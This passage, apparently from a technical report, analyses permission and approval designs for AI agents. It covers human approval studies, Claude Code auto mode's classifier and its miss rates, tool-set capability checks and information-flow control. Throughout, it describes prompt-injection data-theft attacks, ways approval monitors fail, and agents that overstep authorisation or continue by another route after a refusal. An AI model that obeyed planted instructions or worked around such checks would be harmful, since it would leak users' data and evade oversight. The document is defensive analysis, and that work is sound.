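Approving calls one at a time can work better in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or announcing a trip in public. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven, while those who first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data blocked 39.6%.

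Yan's result supports call-level approval less strongly than it first appears to. Most of the rules participants chose required the assistant to ask, and 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that got past the rules did so because a participant approved a prompt. Rules that settled the matter in advance, without a prompt, blocked 31 of 46 actions.

The test conditions probably explain much of the difference between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's prompts used plain language and named the data, recipient or amount involved. There were only 18 of them, and more than a third concerned something the user hadn't requested. Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad command in a long series of technical prompts. A planted email would put a reviewer in much the same position as Anthropic's testers.

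Data from ordinary use suggests that many people have stopped reviewing calls. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weak evidence of carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe, but users' standing rules are stronger evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts off. Automatic approval also appears in 80 of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

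Software practitioners describe themselves as more careful than this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 of them and a survey of 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

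Almost all of these respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 76.6% looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain privileges. People therefore apply much the same criterion as consequence-based approval tiers, and they relax at the three calls that make up the office theft. But 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, so many of them would probably refuse a call to `fetch_url` if the prompt showed that the address contained terms from a contract.

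Adding more prompts would not solve this. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 41 open-source applications and developer kits that connect agents to MCP tools, and found that 32 have no approval step by default. They paired the applications with a sample of tools that can delete data, send messages or move money, and in 60.7% of the pairs the agent could act without waiting for a person's approval. This share would fall to 5.4% if every application asked before using any tool that the tool's maker had not labelled read-only or non-destructive. But the applications would also ask in 82.6% of the pairs with harmless tools, up from 32.5%, and `fetch_url` would still be exempt if it were labelled read-only.

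### Why people reject plans more often than requests

Claude Code can also draw up a plan and ask the user to approve it before starting work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. One possible explanation is that people judge a large unit of work better than a small one, which would be a reason to attach approval to something larger than a call.

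But a rejection rate doesn't measure how well people judge unless we know how many of the plans or requests deserved rejection. If one request in a hundred were dangerous and users caught 13.6% of those, as the testers did, they would refuse about 0.14% of all requests because of danger. Nearly all of the 3% would then be refusals for other reasons. The same could be true of plans, which people can reject for being vague, too long or not what they had in mind.

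*Waypoint* (2026), which compared two ways of reviewing a coding agent's plans, supports this reading. Participants asked for more detail about what a plan already contained, or for a different presentation. With the agent's ordinary plan mode, 16 sessions produced 39 plans, so revision was common even though nobody had planted anything dangerous for participants to find.

People seem to give plans more thought than single prompts. Reviewing and revising plans in the ordinary mode took 8.2 minutes on average, whereas Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each prompt. But more time does not guarantee better judgement. The three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people who checked a detailed list of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A clearer display, which spelled out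 the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

Plans are also weak against prompt injection. If the office assistant writes its plan before it reads the inbox, the plan can't include what the competitor's email will tell it to do. The employee would approve a sensible plan to compare prices, and the theft would happen afterwards. The difference between 39% and 3% therefore shows only that users are more willing to send a plan back, not that approving larger units is safer.

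### How auto mode uses the rest of the session

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they tend to offer a choice between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that users can barely inspect or control. Claude Code's auto mode is a reviewer of the second type. It has become the normal way to use Claude Code. Recent versions start in it on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

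Claude Code's auto mode still decides one call at a time, but it takes into account more than the call itself. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, some calls run without a check, such as reading files or editing them inside the project folder. All other calls, including shell commands, web requests and calls to third-party tools, go to a classifier, a separate language model that decides whether each call may run. The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, it reasons about the call at more length, which removes most of the false alarms.

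The classifier judges intent from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls so far. It counts an action as authorised only if the user asked for it, rather than the agent choosing it by itself. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" of a project does not authorise the agent to delete a whole batch of them from a shared server.

The classifier also checks where a call sends data. According to Anthropic's documentation, it trusts only the project the user is working on by default, and an organisation can add its own repositories, storage and web domains. A newer check looks up whether a repository is public or private before the agent sends code there. A consequence-based tier treats public and private repositories alike, although the difference between them was crucial in the GitHub attack.

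Anthropic withholds tool results and the agent's explanations from the classifier. Text planted in an email or on a web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent can't argue for a bad call. This removes much of the risk that one attack will mislead both the agent and the classifier. A separate scan looks for planted instructions in tool results and adds a warning to the agent's context. When Anthropic tried showing the classifier everything, it became worse at detecting when the agent overstepped.

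This also means the classifier can't tell where a piece of data came from. In the office theft, it would see the employee's question about prices, a search for "supplier discounts" and a request to a domain the employee never mentioned. One of auto mode's default rules blocks sending data to a service the user never specified, so the classifier might well stop the theft. But the employee never mentioned the supplier's website either, and the assistant found both addresses in emails that the classifier can't read. A strict classifier would block the price list along with the theft, and a lenient one could let both through, especially if the discounts in the address were encoded. The company could add the supplier's domain to the trusted list, but it would then be deciding before the session instead of at the call. Systems that formally track data do record where each piece came from.

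When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it published three measurements.

| What Anthropic tested | Number of actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by its own staff | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% by mistake |
| Real actions in which an agent had overstepped | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts at data theft | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |

The mistaken blocks amount to one call in 250, far fewer interruptions than a prompt for every command. The 17% is less certain because it is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, and changes it made after the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with artificial examples reduced the share missed from 12%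 to 7%.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test from April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues found that auto mode missed 81% of dangerous actions, compared with Anthropic's 17%. Their tasks deliberately left unclear how far the agent was allowed to go. They attribute the difference to the kind of task and do not regard the results as contradictory.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is suggestive at best, because people may choose manual approval for riskier work, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. When it introduced auto mode, it acknowledged that someone who approves every action carefully might be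 worse off switching.

Like a human reviewer, auto mode also can't see what a command will do. Wu and colleagues tested it on 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote files. They used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier, so their results are better evidence about the design than about Anthropic's product. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks. They then replaced the classifier with their own system, Caper, which first runs each command in a sealed environment and gives the approving model a report of what changed. With Caper, harm occurred in 6.9% of the tasks.

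The report also reduced false alarms. Outside Claude Code, giving it to an approving model cut the share of harmless tasks the model blocked from 61.8% to 1.0%, even though those tasks looked identical to the dangerous ones. Making an approver stricter usually means it misses fewer dangerous tasks but blocks more harmless ones, whereas better information reduced both errors.

This method works much less well for web requests. Caper can restore deleted files from an earlier copy, but nobody can take back a request that has reached an attacker's server. So Caper cuts the trial run off from the network and reports any attempted connection, along with the files the program had read beforehand. That report would expose a script that reads a password file and then contacts an unfamiliar server. It would not help much with `fetch_url`, because every use of that tool attempts a connection and the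 contract entered the model's context through a different call.

Refusing a call also leaves the planted instruction in the agent's context. One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several of a coding agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued by another route, and the developer could not tell whether that route respected the refusals. Auto mode tells the agent not to work around a block, and it hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. An agent under an attacker's influence could still try two more channels before the user learned that the first was blocked.

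## How can approval attach to the tool set before work starts?

Before an agent has read anything, a company can decide which tools the agent may hold together, instead of judging calls one at a time. That decision depends only on the list of tools, so a stranger can't influence it with a cleverly written email. Deciding in advance also avoids interrupting anyone during the work.

### How to rate a tool set

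The check has five steps:

1. List everything the agent can use, including whatever its software does automatically.
2. Mark each item with the capabilities it supplies.
3. Combine the marks into one list for the whole set.
4. Compare that list with the combinations the company forbids.
5. If one of them is present, refuse the set, remove or narrow a tool, or require supervision.

The list in the first step has to include more than the tools a user has connected. In EchoLeak, the data left through an image in Copilot's answer, and a list of connected tools would not have included that route. Model Context Protocol's maintainers describe a demonstration that combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar connector and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. They point out that the code tool is just as dangerous when it comes with the agent's own software.

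To turn the result into an approval tier, the company gives each forbidden combination a tier of its own. The tier of a set is then the highest among the tiers of its tools and the tiers of the forbidden combinations it contains. If S is the set and C(S) is the list of all capabilities its tools supply, then:

tier(S) = the maximum of tier(t) for every tool t in S and tier(F) for every forbidden combination F within C(S)

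The tool tiers cover harms an agent can cause with one tool, such as deleting a file, and the combination tiers cover harms that need several tools. Adding a tool to a set can raise the set's tier but never lower it.

For the office assistant, tier 1 runs freely, tier 2 needs a check and tier 3 needs a person's consent. The only combination the company forbids is all three capabilities together, which it puts in tier 3.

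| Tool set | Highest tier of any tool | Capabilities of the set | Tier of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox`, `search_files` | 1 | Private data, untrusted content | 1 |
| `read_inbox`, `search_files`, `fetch_url` | 1 | All three | 3 |
| The same three, with `fetch_url` limited to fixed, trusted addresses | 1 | Private data, untrusted content | 1 |
| The limited set plus `delete_file` | 3 | Private data, untrusted content | 3 |

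Three tools that are each in the lowest tier together form a set in the highest. Consent to a tier 3 set means someone responsible agrees to let the agent start work with it. Each tool call keeps its own tier, because otherwise a person would have to give approval every time the agent read the inbox.

### What a fixed list of addresses changes

Limiting `fetch_url` to listed pages brings the tool set back to tier 1 without removing a tool, because it closes the outward channel. The assistant can still open the supplier's price list if that page is listed. The price list is still untrusted content because the supplier wrote it, but the assistant already reads untrusted content through `read_inbox`.

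It does so only if the list contains complete addresses. If the company approved the supplier's whole domain instead, the model could put confidential figures into an address on that domain. The competitor in the earlier attack would get nothing, but the supplier might also want to know what discounts its rivals give, and it can email the employee as easily as anyone else. The approved domains that leaked data for Microsoft, Salesforce and Google had the same weakness.

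If the model is given complete addresses, it can only choose among them, as Claude could only choose among links in Paul's attack. Choosing among sixteen pages on one server would convey at most four bits per request, and a single page would convey nothing. The mark "no outward channel" therefore reflects a judgement that the remaining channel carries too little information, and can be watched by too few people, to matter.

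This makes more work for employees who deal with new suppliers, because someone has to add each supplier's page before the assistant can read it. If a supplier moves its price list, the tool can't read it until someone updates the list of allowed pages.

### What MCP labels tell such a check

Someone has to label the tools, and a company that connects dozens of them from different makers would rather use existing labels than work out its own. MCP's four hints are the closest thing to a shared set of labels, but they are mainly meant to guide confirmation prompts for single calls.

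| Hint | Assumed if the maker leaves it out | What it tells a check for the three capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Only reads | No | Little, because `fetch_url` only reads |
| Can be destructive | Yes | Nothing about leaks |
| Harmless to repeat | No | Nothing |
| Open world | Yes | The tool may bring in untrusted content, send data out, or both |

None of the hints records whether a tool can access private data, and the open-world hint doesn't distinguish content coming in from data going out. Model Context Protocol's maintainers suggest that software could at least detect when an agent has both closed-world tools that access data and open-world tools that communicate. That would flag `search_files` with `fetch_url`, but it would also flag a calculator with `fetch_url` if the software treated every closed-world tool as a source of private data.

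By March 2026 the Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers had five open proposals for new labels. Engineers at GitHub and OpenAI wrote one of them, on trust and sensitivity, after finding gaps when they ran MCP in their own products. The maintainers also quote a reader of Willison's newsletter who wanted labels for the three capabilities, showing whether a tool reads private data, takes in untrusted content or can exfiltrate data. Labels like these would amount to a manifest, a machine-readable statement of what a tool reads, what it can change and where it can send data. The April charter of MCP's interest group on labels still lists the trust and sensitivity proposal as a draft, and the group can only make recommendations.

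Even with better labels, a company would still have to decide whether to believe them. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how software could use a flag it can't trust. For a set-level check, one sensible policy is to believe an unknown maker's label only when it raises the tier. An attacker has a strong reason to claim falsely that a tool can't send data out, but makers have little reason to lie in the other direction. Whoever runs a remote server sees the arguments the agent sends to it, so a company should count a remote connector run by a stranger as an outward channel, whatever its label.

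The maintainers don't expect labels to enforce anything. They recommend network controls or a sandbox if a company needs a guarantee that a tool can't leak data. In the office example, a label might mark `fetch_url` as opening only approved pages, but the guarantee comes from software that rejects every other address. Labels also don't help the model resist a planted instruction.

According to the maintainers, no MCP software yet let users filter tools by these labels or showed the labels in approval prompts. The closest widely used feature was the read-only mode of GitHub's server, which about 17% of the server's users had turned on. This mode applies a crude rule to the whole tool set by removing every tool that writes, which would have closed the channel used in Invariant Labs' attack.

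Wang and colleagues built a check for skills that runs whenever a user installs a new one, takes less than a millisecond and reports which pairs caused the problem. Its marking is weak because it covers only ten forbidden combinations and relies on the same text search whose hits were mostly false alarms in their audit. An honest manifest from the skill's maker would be better evidence than a search for suspicious words.

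### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT is, in effect, a ready-made tool set with limits on sending data out. OpenAI announced it in February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts in June. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes fixed rules that switch off or limit tools an attacker could use to extract data.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting's help page, lists what the user loses.

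| Function | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only, which may be old or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT may not display them in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web |
| Deep Research | Off |
| Agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | Can't use the network, even with the user's approval |
| Files from the web | ChatGPT can't download them for analysis |

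Users can still upload files and generate images. Stored pages prevent the theft in the office example because the request never reaches the attacker's server. The ShadowLeak attack would also fail, since it depended on Deep Research. The rule for Canvas is especially useful because it removes the option to consent, which a tired user might otherwise take.

The mode considerably reduces function. For example, an employee checking whether a supplier had raised its prices could get a copy of the price list from before the increase. OpenAI says most users don't need the mode. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, welcomed its fixed rules but inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. He also quotes OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, who recommended the mode to people whose position, work or data puts them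 at higher risk and thought the loss of function worthwhile for them.

Lockdown Mode has gaps that a company should include in its own list of tools. It does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a user with a personal account can turn it off for a single chat. In workspaces that a company manages, it does not automatically disable connected apps. OpenAI leaves those to administrators and ranks them by their risk of leaking data:

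- High: any action by an untrusted app, and any write by a trusted app if a stranger might be able to see the result.
- Medium: reading through a trusted app, and writing where only trusted people can see the result.

This ranking accounts for who can observe a change, which consequence-based tiers usually ignore. It would put the support ticket reply in the Supabase attack in the high group, although the reply only adds a row to a database, which is a minor change. OpenAI also warns that data may still escape through enabled apps, "unforeseen combinations of capabilities" or new techniques, so administrators who enable several apps still have to check them together.

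### What companies and governments advise

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for business customers, gives more direct advice on combinations. It tells security teams to review each capability "alone and in combination" and to treat tests of combinations as first-class security tests. It names two dangerous pairs. An agent that can access sensitive data and send information externally could disclose that data, and a shell, which runs commands on a computer, can bypass higher-level controls if it has unrestricted network access.

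Because the first pair leaves out untrusted content, a company that adopted it would also flag an agent that reads only internal files and sends email. The oversharing in Guo and colleagues' study supports this stricter rule. The guide does not say which tier a pair should have. In its example, an agent reads customer records and drafts a reply, and a person approves it before it is sent. The guide notes that this approval doesn't prevent disclosure through another path the agent is allowed to use.

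The guide also covers tool sets that change after approval. An update may give a read-only connector a write action or a new destination. OpenAI recommends keeping the new action blocked until the connector's owner has reviewed it. Without such a rule, an update could move a tool set from tier 1 to tier 3 without anyone adding a tool.

Government advice tends to favour separating functions. The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners tells developers to use separate agents for different functions, with strict controls on handoffs between them, and to restrict tools to an approved list of specific versions. It suggests roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", which would keep the agent that reads text from strangers away from tools that take actions. Its advice to developers lists no forbidden combinations, but one of its hypothetical cases shows why the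 tools need to be assessed together. In that case, a purchasing agent has access to finance systems, email and contracts, and an attacker who compromises a low-risk tool in its workflow gains the power to change contracts and approve payments.

In that case the organisation had checked the agent's permissions only when it first deployed the agent. The guidance warns that an attacker can exploit an old approval, and it recommends checking permissions at each use. A company that relies only on approving the tool set before work starts would be ignoring this advice.

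Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published a simpler principle, which David C takes from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this principle, when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A company wouldn't let a stranger use its privileged tools, so a model that reads strangers' email shouldn't have them either. This forbids more than the trifecta does. A stranger can't search the company's contracts, so the office assistant would lose `search_files` even if it had no way to send anything out. Taken literally, the principle would also bar the assistant from reading the rest of the inbox, because a stranger can't read it. The principle is more useful for deciding which tools to remove first than as a pass-or-fail test.

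In August 2026 the NCSC added interim advice on agents, after several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had authorised. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will replace it. According to DIGIT, the NCSC wants agents always to run in sandboxes that control which local and network resources they can reach, and wants organisations to consider everything an agent could access or influence. Cline's agent might have failed such a review because it shared files with the release process. OpenAI's guide cites the AI Agent Standards Initiative of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), along with an analysis by NIST's AI centre of responses on agent security.

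### Does the rule flag nearly everything?

If nearly every useful agent has all three capabilities, a set-level rule puts nearly every agent in the top tier. Users would then see the same extra warning each time and accept it.

Figures for finished products support this objection. In *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, a report for the security firm Adversa AI, Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) assessed 100 agent products and found all three capabilities in 98 of them. The exceptions were a general assistant and a data engineering agent. The 98% may be somewhat high, because the report defines the third capability as "outbound action" in one place and as the ability to execute tools in another. An agent that runs code in a sealed environment executes tools but may have no way to send anything out. Neelou and colleagues also chose products for their market importance, and such products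 tend to have many features.

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) collected 1,360 MCP servers with 12,230 tools and tested which tools could take in outside text, read private data or send data out. They confirmed at least one of these capabilities in 370 servers (27.2%), and all three in only two. A rule that checked each server separately for all three would therefore flag almost none of them.

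But users connect several servers at once. Zhao and colleagues found tools that take in outside text in 128 servers, tools that read private data in 155 and tools that send data out in 96. Based on these counts, if a user picked servers at random, the chances of getting all three capabilities would be as follows.

| Servers connected | Chance that the set has all three |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 4% |
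| 10 | 21% |
| 20 | 60% |

The real chances are probably higher. Zhao and colleagues could not test everything, because about 30% of the servers required access tokens that were hard to get. Many agents also come with their own tools for reading files and opening web pages, and people choose servers that are useful together. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives the example of a product manager who connects a data warehouse, two project trackers, email and a customer support system. Those five connections very likely supply all three capabilities. No survey seems to have counted how many users' own configurations supply all three. A company would need that number to predict how often its rule would apply.

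A flagged set can also be hard to exploit. Zhao and colleagues built ten chains of three tools, with one tool for each capability, and attacked each chain ten times in the coding assistant Cursor, which they had set to run tools without asking. Of the 100 attacks, 36 succeeded. The most vulnerable chain, which fetched a web page, read a file and sent an email, leaked data eight times. Another chain, which the set-level rule puts in the same tier, never leaked data. It combined a web scraper, a work planner and a tool for naming music collections, and apparently nothing led the model to use them together.

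So the objection holds if the company's only response to a top-tier tool set is to ask for consent. A prompt about a tool set gives a person even less information than a prompt about a single call, because nobody yet knows what the agent will read or send. People who have stopped reading prompts about single calls are unlikely to read carefully a warning that appears for almost every agent.

The objection is much weaker if the company changes the set instead. The office assistant moved from tier 3 to tier 1 when its developers limited `fetch_url`, and nobody had to approve anything afterwards. An administrator can make such a change once for a thousand employees, with more time and information than any of them would have in the middle of a task. Neelou and colleagues recommend focusing on outgoing traffic because an operator can actually close that path. They found that controls on output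 were the weakest defence across the products they assessed. A company can also give employees smaller sets for particular jobs, which *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* recommends to make the trifecta less likely. The product manager, for instance, could leave email disconnected while analysing sales data.

Some tasks still need the full tool set. If an employee asks the assistant to research new suppliers and compare their offers with existing contracts, the assistant needs private data and web pages that nobody could have listed in advance. A set-level rule can only block this work or require supervision throughout. The restrictions would be the same whether the assistant had so far read only the company's own files or had just opened a stranger's email.

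## How can approval depend on what has already happened in the session?

The software that runs an agent can track what has entered the context and involve a person only once the session has become dangerous, such as when an assistant has read both the company's own files and public web pages. Until then, the assistant either has nothing confidential to send or has not read anything that could contain a stranger's instructions.

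### A record with two entries

The simplest design keeps two yes-or-no entries for each session: whether the context contains untrusted content, and whether it contains private data. Both start at "no". A tool result can change an entry to "yes", and it stays "yes" until the session ends because the text stays in the context. Before every outward call, the software checks both entries. If both are "yes", the call needs a person's approval; otherwise it runs.

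Suppose the employee asks the office assistant to compare the prices in the supplier's latest email with the contract and with the online price list, and pastes in the address of the list. The assistant can read the email, open the contract and fetch the price list in different orders.

| Order | Call | Untrusted content so far | Private data so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page first | `fetch_url` | No | No | Runs |
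| | `search_files` | Yes | No | Runs |
| | `read_inbox` | Yes | Yes | Runs, because it sends nothing out |
| Inbox first | `read_inbox` | No | No | Runs |
| | `search_files` | Yes | Yes | Runs, because it sends nothing out |
| | `fetch_url` | Yes | Yes | Needs approval |

If the assistant opens the web page before reading the inbox, nobody has to approve anything, because its context doesn't yet contain contract figures it could include in a web address or a stranger's request it could be following. If it reads the inbox first, someone must approve the `fetch_url` call, which sent the discounts to the competitor in the attack. The assistant can open the page first only because the employee supplied the address. If it had to find the address in the supplier's email, it would have to read the inbox first.

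The design also interrupts honest work. If the assistant reads the inbox first, the prompt appears whether the address belongs to the supplier or the competitor, and the employee still has to tell them apart. `read_inbox` also sets both entries at once, so an assistant that starts with email will ask about every web page from then on.

The design suits agents whose tasks often involve only one kind of text. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an experimental version in GitHub Copilot's command-line agent. Text from public repositories counts as untrusted and text from private ones as private, and an agent that has read both cannot post publicly. This rule would have stopped Invariant Labs' attack on the GitHub connector. An agent that works only in public repositories, or only in private ones, finishes its work without an approval prompt.

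Microsoft has also built such a record into its Agent Framework, a kit for developers. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes a session in which an agent sorts bug reports. One report contains an instruction to open `.env`, a file that often contains passwords, and post the contents as a comment. When the agent reads the report, the software marks the context as untrusted. If the agent then opens the file, the software allows this but marks the context as private. It then blocks the comment because the commenting tool accepts only public data. Developers can replace the refusal with an approval prompt that names the tool and the label responsible.

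In this example, private data alone is enough to stop the comment. This is stricter than requiring both entries, and it also prevents an agent from posting a password by mistake when no attacker is involved. Claude Code's auto mode also considers earlier calls, but a language model makes the decision, whereas a fixed rule gives the same answer every time.

### Closing the channel before opening the files

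If the software controls the order of the work, it can avoid the approval prompt altogether. It can use the one-way switch from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, which turns off external communication before the agent opens internal systems. The switch is one-way because, once the context holds both a stranger's text and private data, restoring communication would let that text direct the agent to send the data out.

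Such a switch would let the office assistant research new suppliers and compare their offers with existing contracts, a task that a set-level rule could only block or put under supervision. The assistant first collects offers from the web. Its software then turns off `fetch_url` and any other outward channel, such as images in answers, before making `search_files` available. The reverse order would not work, because the contracts would be in the context while the assistant visited pages written by strangers.

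The assistant can't go back to a supplier's website in the same session, even if the comparison raises a question that only the website can answer. A planted instruction could also still distort the comparison.

### Policies on the path so far

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give the general form of such rules. They define a policy as a function of four things:

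π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose. P is the path so far, meaning every completed step and what it returned. s\* is the agent's proposed next action. Σ is the state of the wider organisation, such as which other agents have accessed which data. The result is the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy.

In the simple case of the two-entry record, the function returns 1 if s\* is an outward call and P includes both untrusted content and private data, and 0 otherwise. Ordinary tool permissions also fit the form, but they don't depend on P, so they apply the same rule to an email whether the agent sends it before or after reading the contracts. A policy that depends only on A can run before work starts, as a check of the tool set does.

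Kaptein and colleagues also describe a graduated policy against data theft. It scores each outward call by dividing the sensitivity of the most sensitive data the agent has touched by the highest possible sensitivity. If contracts rate 3 on a scale that ends at 4, every outward call after the agent reads one scores 0.75. The software only needs to keep a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity so far and whether a person has given approval, rather than reread the whole path each time.

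When several policies apply, the software combines their scores into the probability that the action violates at least one:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

The organisation sets thresholds that determine whether the action passes, stops, or waits while the software asks a person or gives the agent a hint. An approval becomes a step in the path, so later policies can check for it.

The formula can combine several low scores into a high one. Ten policies that each return 5% combine to 40%, so an organisation might block an action that no single policy would have blocked. The formula also treats the policies as independent, so two policies that react to the same fact count it twice. More basically, nobody has shown that the scores are probabilities. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, and they treat the scores in their own product as indications of severity. Until someone compares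 such scores with actual violations, 0.75 means little more than "high". This matters less if most useful policies are yes-or-no rules, as they expect.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, points out that most existing software for enforcing access rules judges each request separately, so it can't forbid an external message because of something the agent read earlier. Tallam also wants more outcomes than "allow" and "deny", including changing a call's arguments or narrowing what the agent may do from then on.

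There is some evidence that rules about combinations of calls catch dangerous workflows that single-call rules can't. For *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) wrote 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and eight with several steps. Their full set of rules judged all 20 correctly. When they removed the combination rules from one version, an ordinary program, it still judged all 12 single calls correctly but only four of the eight workflows. It let the other four, all dangerous, run. In one of their examples, a database tool and a GitHub project tool were each acceptable alone, but using them in that order would have sent database records to an outside service.

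Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect score shows mainly that the rules work as written. The drop from eight workflows to four is more informative, because it supports their conclusion that checking single calls is easy but checking how calls combine is hard.

### Labels on each piece of data

A record for the whole session is crude. *AgentKernel* (2026) calls this approach sound but unusable for an agent's memory, because a single excerpt from an untrusted web page restricts everything saved from that session. The alternative is to label each piece of data by its origin and sensitivity, and use the labels to decide where that data and anything made from it may go. Computer scientists call this information-flow control, and it dates back to the 1970s.

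A label can be a list of people who may read something. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco has asked about the figures, which he isn't yet allowed to see. Whatever the agent writes after reading both emails may go only to people who could read both:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The software therefore stops the agent from sending the reply to Marco by itself. If Priya had copied Marco on the preview, he would be on both lists and the agent could send the reply. This example involves no attacker, but the rule still catches the kind of oversharing that Guo and colleagues found in office tasks.

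Such labels are hard to use with language models because anything a model writes could depend on any part of its context. Unless the software can rule out a dependency, it has to give every output the restrictions of everything in the context, which has the same effect as a session-wide record. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, avoid this by keeping restricted data out of the context. Both build on a pattern Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans the work and calls tools, while a second, "quarantined" model reads untrusted text but has no tools.

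The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains that CaMeL separates the steps of a task from the data that passes through them. The planning model turns the user's request into a program before any tool returns data. In the office example, the competitor's email could not add a search for discounts, because the list of steps would already exist when the assistant read the inbox. But the plan can't depend on what the tools return, so CaMeL can't handle a request to do whatever Anna asked for in her last email.

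FIDES is more flexible. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, label data as trusted or untrusted and also record who may read it. When a tool returns something that would add a restriction to the context, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model then has three options:

- It can pass the variable to another tool unread, for example to forward three emails to a colleague.
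- It can have the quarantined model answer a question about the contents in a fixed form, such as yes or no.
- It can open the variable, and its context then takes on the restrictions of the contents.

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so a company might allow it to influence an action even if it comes from an untrusted email. But a policy that releases such answers about private data would also have to count them, because seven are enough to convey any whole-number discount from 0% to 99%.

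When Costa and colleagues gave FIDES suitable policies, it stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection. Under the same policies, it completed 8% more tasks than a simple agent with GPT-4o, and 16% more with the reasoning model o1.

Labels can also reduce the number of approvals. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on AgentDojo with the model o3-mini and counted how often a person would have had to approve something in the completed tasks.

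| When the agent needs approval | Approvals | Tasks completed without any |
|---|---|---|
| Every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Calls that break a policy, with one label for the context | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| Calls that break a policy, with FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| The same, with a model that knows the policies (Prudentia) | About 17 | 59.1% |

A single label for the whole context cut approvals by a third, and FIDES cut them by about 60%, with similar overall completion rates. Kolluri and colleagues' system, Prudentia, saved few further approvals but finished more tasks without interrupting anyone, because the model planned around the restrictions. The experiment measured interruptions under harmless conditions and assumed that people approve every legitimate request. It didn't test how well people would spot dangerous requests, although fewer prompts should at least tire them less.

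### ChainCaps: a budget of permitted destinations

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, label data by where it may still go. The labels address what they call "permission laundering", in which an agent passes restricted data through a series of permitted calls until the data reaches a place it should not. ChainCaps is a program that sits between an agent and its MCP tools and inspects every call and result.

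Each value has a budget, which is the set of destinations it may still reach. A destination combines an operation with a scope, such as sending data to web addresses with a certain prefix or writing files in a certain folder. Permission for a wide scope includes the narrower scopes within it. The company sets a starting budget for each source of data. Each tool has a manifest listing where it can send data and the largest budget its output may have.

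When a tool t combines values x₁ to xₖ into a new value y, the new budget is the intersection of the old ones and the tool's own limit:

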